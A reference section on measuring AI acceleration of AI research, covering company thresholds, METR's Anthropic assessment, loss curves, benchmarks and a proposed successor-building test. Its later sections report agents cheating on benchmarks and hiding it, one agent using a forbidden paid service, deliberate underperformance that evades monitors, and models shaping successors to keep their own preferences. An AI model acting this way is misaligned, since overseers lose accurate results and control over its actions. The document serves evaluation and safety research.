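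In 2025 Anthropic's policy also had a threshold based on individual workers, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to have strong security and make a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from models pursuing goals of their own.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set two thresholds for AI-driven research. A model reached "High" if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as an assistant would, and OpenAI then had to tighten security. A model reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI R&D, and OpenAI then had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 had one threshold for accelerating AI R&D and another for automating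 it, and recommended stronger protection against model theft for the second. Companies revise these policies often, so the wording may have changed since.

| Threshold | Unit | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | One researcher | AI does the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rate of progress | Progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | One assistant | Each researcher gains the equivalent of a skilled engineer |
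| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | One researcher, or rate of progress | AI becomes a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind acceleration, September 2025 | Rate of progress | AI use makes progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind automation, September 2025 | A research team | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

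The evidence a company needs depends on the unit its threshold uses. The company can test whether a model can replace a researcher by giving it a researcher's tasks or by asking the staff who work with it. To test whether progress has doubled, it needs a consistent record of progress over several years and a way to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

None of these thresholds matches the successor criterion. By Amdahl's law, a company could double its speed while people still did up to half of the original work, or increase it fivefold while they did up to a fifth. Google DeepMind's automation threshold comes closest, but an AI that could replace any one team might still need people to choose between the teams' projects and decide what to release.

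A system could also meet the successor criterion without reaching a threshold set at double speed, because AI research could run without people and still not get faster. A framework that measured only the rate of progress would not detect when people stopped being necessary, which matters for safety even without a speedup.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside measurement so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees between August 12 and October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to models, which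 METR used mostly to analyze data.

Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that it saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

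The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test at the same time. In its usual form, the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 0.2, a model scores 88% when its capability is 10 points above the difficulty, 98% at 20 points above, and 99.8% at 30. An old benchmark therefore can't distinguish between the best models, and the index needs a steady supply of harder ones.

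Anthropic has its own index, which the online digest *Epoch AI* says covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few results connect Epoch's data with Anthropic's, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's figures for the speedup:

| Calculation | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times |
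| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

At 1.9 times the earlier rate, Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that one way of analyzing the data is correct. The wider range extends down to 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

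METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would suggest that the 1.9 is inflated. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In that case, the 1.9 would be a reasonable estimate for Anthropic, but this would also suggest that the 1.4 depends partly on how hard other companies try to do well on benchmarks.

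The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz says including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. He thinks that with only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

METR's overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared it. The finding surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

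### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably influenced the first part of the speedup in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, says that Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that AI is now mainly responsible.

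The redactions are the biggest weakness in the public case. METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table describing what it could and could not discuss, and was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have resolved the question. Outsiders still have to take the 80% largely on trust. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to see the full version, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

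*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread begun that year, responds to METR's assessment with an objection that uses only public data and looks at the companies separately. In Epoch's index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's doubling to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

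This is a strong alternative explanation for the benchmark trend. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but not the guess that AI is mainly responsible for keeping the pace up now. Future data could help decide between the two explanations. A single improvement in training method should raise the rate of progress once, after which the rate should hold steady or fall. If Anthropic's rate rises again without a new method or faster growth in compute, AI will be a much more likely cause.

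### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already crossed the July threshold. Anthropic was slightly more cautious, writing that same week in its S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the US public) that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads the second condition. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, so that AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.8 times the old one. Anthropic would then have crossed the threshold if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if AI must account for a full doubling by itself.

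Anthropic and METR had already disagreed about Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. Brinsa writes that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

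METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these measurements. A company that waits until it is sure it has passed 2 will act late. For an early warning, a better rule would be to act as soon as 2 falls within the range of plausible values. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 meets that condition.

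### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra's November essay, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward in three steps from the doubling.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute, whose growth rates add together. Suppose better algorithms supplied 60% of past progress and extra compute supplied 40%. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must supply 160% of the old total for progress to be twice as fast, which means improving about 2.7 times as fast as before (1.6/0.6). Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

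The second step separates labor from the computing power that researchers use for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, both matter equally:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labor × compute for experiments)

If compute for experiments stays the same, labor must rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. Cotra's very uncertain final estimate is about ten times as much labor. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside.

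She notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models. Their agreement with her estimate is encouraging but weak evidence, because her figure could easily have come out much lower. If labor mattered more than compute, with a labor exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms would require only about four times the labor.

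The calculation can also be run in reverse, to estimate the speedup in AI progress from a report that AI has made engineers several times as productive. The speedup can be small because, according to *My picture of the present in AI*, engineering is only part of the relevant labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms supply perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress.

### What surveys can miss

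The simplest way to measure uplift is to ask people. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and the median reported change in speed was threefold. When asked about value with the same wording for each date, participants estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

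METR expected gains in speed to overstate gains in value. Suppose an analyst spends one hour using AI to draw charts that would have taken three hours by hand. The analyst worked three times as fast, but if the charts weren't worth three hours of work, the gain in value is much smaller. Participants' answers were broadly consistent with each other, but that doesn't make them accurate, and METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the true effects are as large as reported.

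Companies' surveys of their own staff also have problems. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2x among its heaviest users and an average above 3x, which suggests that a few very high answers raised the average. In a thread quoted online by wunan, the researcher Hjalmar Wijk said he suspected the numbers were inflated. If they were accurate, he wrote, even the most aggressive published scenarios would have underestimated progress.

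People may also mean different things by "four times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets Anthropic's claim strictly. Under this interpretation, the company would be indifferent between its current situation and one with no AI in which its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered a gain of that size very unlikely. A respondent thinking only about coding could honestly answer "four times" without believing the stricter claim.

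Surveys can also fail to detect danger. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the report's evidence didn't support it. METR criticized the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and said that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

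A small sample is a serious weakness when the important answer is rare. If one in seven researchers at a company believed that a model could already replace a junior colleague, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 5% of the time, and the company could then report that nobody thought so. METR recommended larger samples, more detailed answer options and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

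METR also had a more basic objection, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Everyone at a company might truthfully say that a model can't replace a person, even if the company's research had already doubled in speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic also relied on internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, but outsiders could not see that evidence either.

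### What code volume can miss

Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer and warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but the figure may still help set a lower limit on that gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried several standard economic models. They all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming today's code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

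The gain in research output depends heavily on the quality of the code. Suppose research output rises with the square root of the amount of useful code, with other work held constant. Eight times as much code would then produce about 2.8 times as much research if all of it were useful. If the AI's code is twice as long as a person's for the same task, useful code increases only fourfold and research output doubles. If half of that useful code also goes into tools that nobody would otherwise have bothered to build, and that add little to research, research output is only about 1.4 times as high.

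Code volume also leaves out work other than coding. A researcher who drops a bad project after talking to an AI for an hour may save months of work, but the company's code count will go down.

### What time horizons can miss

METR's time horizon is a direct measure of model performance. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

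Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that public models' abilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

METR had begun to run out of difficult tasks months earlier. When METR tested Mythos Preview in the spring, only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reported. With five tasks, one more success raises the success rate by 20 percentage points. METR called measurements in that range unstable and stopped giving precise estimates.

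Even a precise horizon of 16 hours wouldn't mean that a company could leave a model alone for that long, because the model fails half of the tasks of that length. Its horizon at 80% reliability is shorter. Most of the tasks also have answers that evaluators can check, whereas it is hard to assign a length to deciding which research direction deserves a year of work. A model could therefore have a very long horizon and still lack research taste. The method can also understate AI's contribution, because it tests public models while companies use stronger ones internally.

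Time horizons are also a poor measure of how fast a company is progressing. A model with twice the horizon may save its users a lot of time, or hardly any if human review or a shortage of chips limits their pace. Anthropic's threshold and METR's assessment both concern the rate of progress, so horizons can support a claim that a company has crossed the threshold but can't establish it alone.

### What pretraining loss can miss

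Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of this loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants companies to use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

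overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing the company's groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithm is the natural one, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece a probability of about 37%, and the mathematical model about 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at between 0.68 and 0.70.

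Loss could reach that range soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published values, leaving out an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. At the new rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, compared with more than three years at the old rate.

Loss is a useful measure because it has no pass mark to saturate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on how many lines of code an engineer merges. But it can't show why progress sped up. gw attributes OpenAI's break to delayed research and renewed scaling, and criticizes METR for leaving that explanation out of its analysis. OpenAI also measured its loss on a fixed, private sample of its own code, so its values can't be compared with another company's unless the companies agree on a shared sample.

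Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in response to Pachocki. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could therefore make a model much better at AI research without changing its loss.

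Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. If the limits relied on loss alone, a company could keep the promise and still automate its research through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in 2026, but Epoch's capability index and a similar one called MCI do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In a research note on December 5, METR suggested an explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A base model's loss is measured without such reasoning, while a benchmark score can depend heavily on it. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes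 less thoroughly than its full reports.

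## How a direct test of successor-building could be run

Company thresholds mostly measure the speed of AI research, but a fast laboratory may still depend on its people. A direct test would be to tell a system to build its successor and see what it produces. Burtsev observes that existing tests measure parts of the development loop, but don't show how better research ability affects the next round of development. A full test could still use some of their methods.

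### Research tasks and reproduced papers

RE-Bench, a METR benchmark from 2024, consists of seven research engineering tasks. Each participant gets a working solution to improve, a machine with one to six powerful chips and a way to score their progress. People and AI agents work under the same conditions. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) says the benchmark compares how much people and agents get done in a fixed time.

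In all these tasks, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. Models are still weak at creating tests. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A system with this weakness would need people to find out whether its successor was better.

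In PaperBench, an agent has to rebuild a published machine learning paper from scratch, and an AI grader scores the attempt against a detailed checklist that the paper's authors helped to prepare. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) covers 12 research areas and adds a safeguard in which evaluators rerun the agent's work from a clean start. But in both benchmarks the agent is given a paper that already contains the idea and the expected result, so neither tests whether an agent can decide what to try.

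### Training another model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent a small pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one chip. The agents could search the internet but received no starter code or training data. The study used four such models and seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

The pretrained models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the versions released by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. The comparison with developers is uneven because they spend thousands of hours of chip time and want a broadly useful model, whereas each agent could concentrate on one benchmark. One agent trained Google's Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's own version scored 67%.

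Some of the agents' gains were easy to get. Pretrained models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format. Showing the models a few worked examples, without any training, raised their average score to 18.1%.

Agents have improved since that study. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% on one of the four models, compared with 44.8% for the developer's version. The agent's version scored higher on function calling but much lower on creative writing (13.6% against 49.2%). This result predates the strongest current models.

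Higher scores may also reflect more human help. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that guide an agent through the work, including one that separates it into planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself supplies practice tasks that let a model learn the job in advance. Such training is legitimate, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that an agent could work out how to do an unfamiliar research job.

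A more basic difference between PostTrainBench and successor-building is that the agents trained models much weaker than themselves, with at most about four billion parameters. Making a weak model somewhat better is easier than building a model better than the agent itself.

### Changing the algorithm or the researcher

An agent can raise a model's score by adjusting settings without changing how the model learns. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would change the learning method itself. An agent had four hours to rewrite the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. The evaluators then ran its code from a clean start for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with a program the agent couldn't access.

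The scale runs from 0, for a model that has learned nothing useful, to 1, for a perfect result, with the original algorithm's result set at 0.1. The best system, using Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Of 290 attempts, 124 scored below 0.1, which means they made the algorithm worse. The scale makes progress look small, since a perfect result can mean predicting every word with certainty, which no algorithm could achieve. There was no human team for comparison.

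Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone. The other 122 scored higher on average, 0.226 against 0.126.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE² that rewrites a research agent's software without changing the underlying AI models. In eight days, it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the human-built agent on four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites.

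Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an ignition test, to see whether an improved agent was also better at improving agents. An agent from partway through the run and the human-built one each proposed the rewrites in three separate runs of 50 steps. Their average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The researchers call the result inconclusive and say it would be prohibitively expensive to do enough further runs to settle it.

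| Test | What the agent produces | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | A better solution to an engineering problem | The problem, a first solution and the scoring |
| PaperBench | A reproduction of published research | The idea and the expected result |
| PostTrainBench | A better version of a small model | The pretrained model and the target |
| AI4AI-Bench | A better training algorithm | A starting model, a working algorithm and the scoring |
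| AIDE² | A better research agent | The underlying models, the tasks and the rule for accepting changes |

None of these tests requires an agent to commit computing power to a large training run or deploy what it has built.

### A protocol for the whole loop

The protocol below is this reference's own construction from published ideas. It has seven steps:

1. Outside evaluators list the system's parts and save a copy of them. They fix the computing power, data and time for each round, and decide how large a gain must be to count.
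2. The system receives one instruction, which is to build a better version of itself that can do the same. It chooses what to try, trains the new model and predicts how much better it will be.
3. The evaluators log every human action as supplies, permission or judgment. Replacing a broken chip is supplies, and approving a training run unchanged is permission. Pointing out a bug is judgment, and only judgment counts as help.
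4. The system hands over its code and training data. The evaluators use them to train the model again from a clean start.
5. Outsiders score the new model and its builder on tasks that neither has seen. The tasks cover AI research and general abilities, so that a gain in one can't hide damage to the other.
6. A human team and an automated search program try to improve the same starting model with the same budget.
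7. The new model builds the next one. The saved copy of the original system tries to improve the same model, as a control.

The human team should have the same chips and number of days, with wages and AI fees reported separately. Long tests with real people are rare because they are expensive. By January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

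METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot whose design could make the comparison fairer. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A successor test could randomly assign researchers to work with the system, with an older model or without AI. Comparing the system alone with people alone would also give evidence about parity in Cotra's sense.

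The test includes a search program because enough computing power can produce gains without much insight. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine methods of choosing training settings, each with 24 hours of chip time. Conventional search beat language-model agents within a fixed set of options, though a combination of the two did best. The language models were small, so leading agents might do better. If a system gains four points and the search program gains three, most of the system's improvement may come from computing power.

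### An example with three generations

Suppose three invented systems, Larch, Linden and Maple, each initially score 40 on the outsiders' tests. Every round has the same budget and lasts 30 days.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larch | 40 | 50 | 51 | 51 | 10, 1, 0 |
| Linden | 40 | 44 | 48 | 52 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Maple | 40 | 44 | 50 | 59 | 4, 6, 9 |

A test that stopped after one round would rank Larch first, but Larch had found one good improvement and its later versions could add little to it. Linden and Maple each built three better successors in a row, so both pass the three-round test. Only Maple's rate of improvement rose, but the successor criterion doesn't require a rising rate.

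Maple's gains could rise even if its later versions were no better at building, because points might be easier to gain at 50 than at 40. Running the saved copy of the original system on the same starting model can show whether the builder improved. In round 3, Maple's newest version starts from a model that scores 50 and builds one that scores 59. If the original system can raise that model only to 55, the newer builder's improvement accounts for four of the nine points. If the original also reaches 59, building ability hasn't improved.

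The control could also show progress that isn't visible in Linden's steady gains. Suppose the original Linden, working on the same starting models, gains 4, 3 and 2 points. That would mean the problems are getting harder and each new Linden is just enough better as a researcher to keep the gains steady.

Such conclusions require repeated runs. Suppose results typically vary by three points from run to run. With three runs per builder, the standard error of the difference between two builders would be about 2.4 points, so a four-point difference could easily be luck. With 12 runs each, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and a four-point difference becomes convincing. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes running each solution 200 times to get reliable scores, but that is practical only when training takes very little compute.

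Evaluators should fix their rule for accepting a result before anyone sees the results, because the choice of rule can matter almost as much as the agent's work. In a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, one baseline had an official record of 3,250 steps but needed 3,290 under Prime Intellect's own verification rule. GPT-5.5 then reduced this to 3,234. That 56-step gain is only slightly larger than the 40-step difference between the two rules.

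### Small models and larger ones

This protocol is hard to run cheaply because a model small enough to train at low cost probably can't do AI research, and training a successor to one that can is expensive. PostTrainBench avoids this problem by having strong agents train weak models, and AIDE² by leaving the underlying models unchanged. Neither approach works for a test in which each new model builds the next. The most practical candidate might be a capable older model, well behind the frontier.

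Even then, the improvements might not carry over to larger models, just as the Claude agents' 97% result on supervising a stronger model did not. For example, if a new training method adds eight points at the test's scale, four with ten times the computing power and one with 100 times, it would be unwise to expect any gain at 1,000 times. Evaluators could check for this by having the system predict each successor's results at two or three scales, then retraining the successor at those scales.

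A small test could also wrongly fail a system that would succeed with more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that work only at larger scale, which a small test would miss.

### Gaming and borrowed improvement

Agents already cheat in tests like this. Rank and colleagues had an AI judge check PostTrainBench runs for cheating, and it flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of 84 runs. In one case, the agent had copied test problems into its training data and changed the function names, apparently to hide the copying. After repeated failures, an agent using Kimi K2.5 submitted a model that the developer had already trained.

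The link between capability and cheating is weak. Rank and colleagues see one because the best agent cheated most often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and was never flagged. In AIDE², the share of cases in which the agent raised its score without a matching real improvement fell from 55% to 32% as the agent got better.

Retraining from a clean start prevents an agent from submitting somebody else's finished model. Hidden scoring prevents it from adjusting its work to the final test, though the separation can be incomplete, as in some AI4AI-Bench tasks where agents took practice measurements on data from the same collection as the final evaluation. A stricter test would use tasks written after the system had handed over its code. A round with proven cheating should count as a failure, because a system allowed to repeat the round could keep cheating until it wasn't caught.

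Borrowed ability is harder to define. If a stronger model writes the training examples, the successor's improvement may come from that model. The evaluators should block every model that isn't on the original list and search the fixed training data for text that stronger models wrote. The system may still teach its successor, but the successor has to beat the system, so imitating it won't be enough.

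### Cost and danger

PostTrainBench is fairly cheap. Covering all 28 combinations costs up to about $840 in chip time, plus roughly $600 to $750 in model fees for Opus 4.6. The three-generation protocol needs 11 separate projects. The first round has three because the system and its saved copy are still the same, and each later round has four. With a budget of $1 million per project, three repetitions would cost $33 million and twelve would cost $132 million. Evaluators could save money by running the controls only in the last round, but they would learn less about when the builders improved.

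The test is also dangerous because success would produce an AI that can build its own successors. Instructions alone can't contain such an AI. In PostTrainBench, an agent using GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged early that it wasn't allowed to use a paid AI service to create training data. About four and a half hours later, after many failed attempts, it used one anyway. By then, the rule had probably dropped out of the text the model could see.

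A successor could also score well on tests of ability but inherit unwanted goals that those tests wouldn't reveal. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines whether a model allowed to configure its successor would train that successor to follow the operator or to continue the model itself. A model that regards the successor as another self has a reason to reproduce its own preferences instead of following its instructions.

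The system should run on isolated machines with a fixed number of chips, and the evaluators should inspect each successor before it starts the next round. Inspection doesn't count as help unless the evaluators tell the system what they found. The evaluators should be able to stop the test at any point, and should lock away or delete the successors afterward. For a fair comparison, the human team would also have to work without the internet.

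The evaluators also need a guaranteed right to publish their scores and intervention logs, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. Details of a successful training method could still stay secret.

### Deployment without release

Evaluators can test deployment in a copy of the service with simulated users. The system would first move a small share of users to the new model, watch for faults, and then either continue or switch back.

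Deployment also involves deciding when not to release a model. Evaluators could give the system ten candidate models, three of which have hidden faults, such as failing in one language or becoming slow under heavy use. A script that releases everything would deploy the three bad models along with the seven good ones. Evaluators should therefore report both how many good candidates the system released and how many bad ones it withheld.

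Testers should record permission separately from the deployment score, because an owner can give or withdraw it without changing the system, as in the example of Cedar. A simulation can't reproduce everything real users do, so a good score is evidence of skill at deployment but doesn't show that a particular release would be safe.

### What would refute a claim

A claim that a system meets the successor criterion should specify the system, the budget and the tests. Any of these results would refute it:

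- The log shows that a person supplied judgment the system needed, and the system can't succeed without it.
- The new model is no better than its builder on unseen tasks, after enough repetitions to detect the gain agreed on in advance.
- The new model is better, but can't build a better successor of its own with the stated budget.
- The gain disappears when evaluators remove leaked test questions or outside models.
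- In the deployment test, the system can't move users safely or regularly releases faulty models.

A system doesn't have to beat the human team or improve faster each round to meet the criterion. Like the random searcher Rowan, a system that does no better than automated search could still meet it without being generally intelligent.

A single failed run would not refute the claim, because training results vary. Evaluators also cannot assume that the system did its best. Rank and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in machine learning experiments without simple monitors detecting it. Repeated failure would refute the claim for the stated budget, but the system might still succeed with more chips or time.
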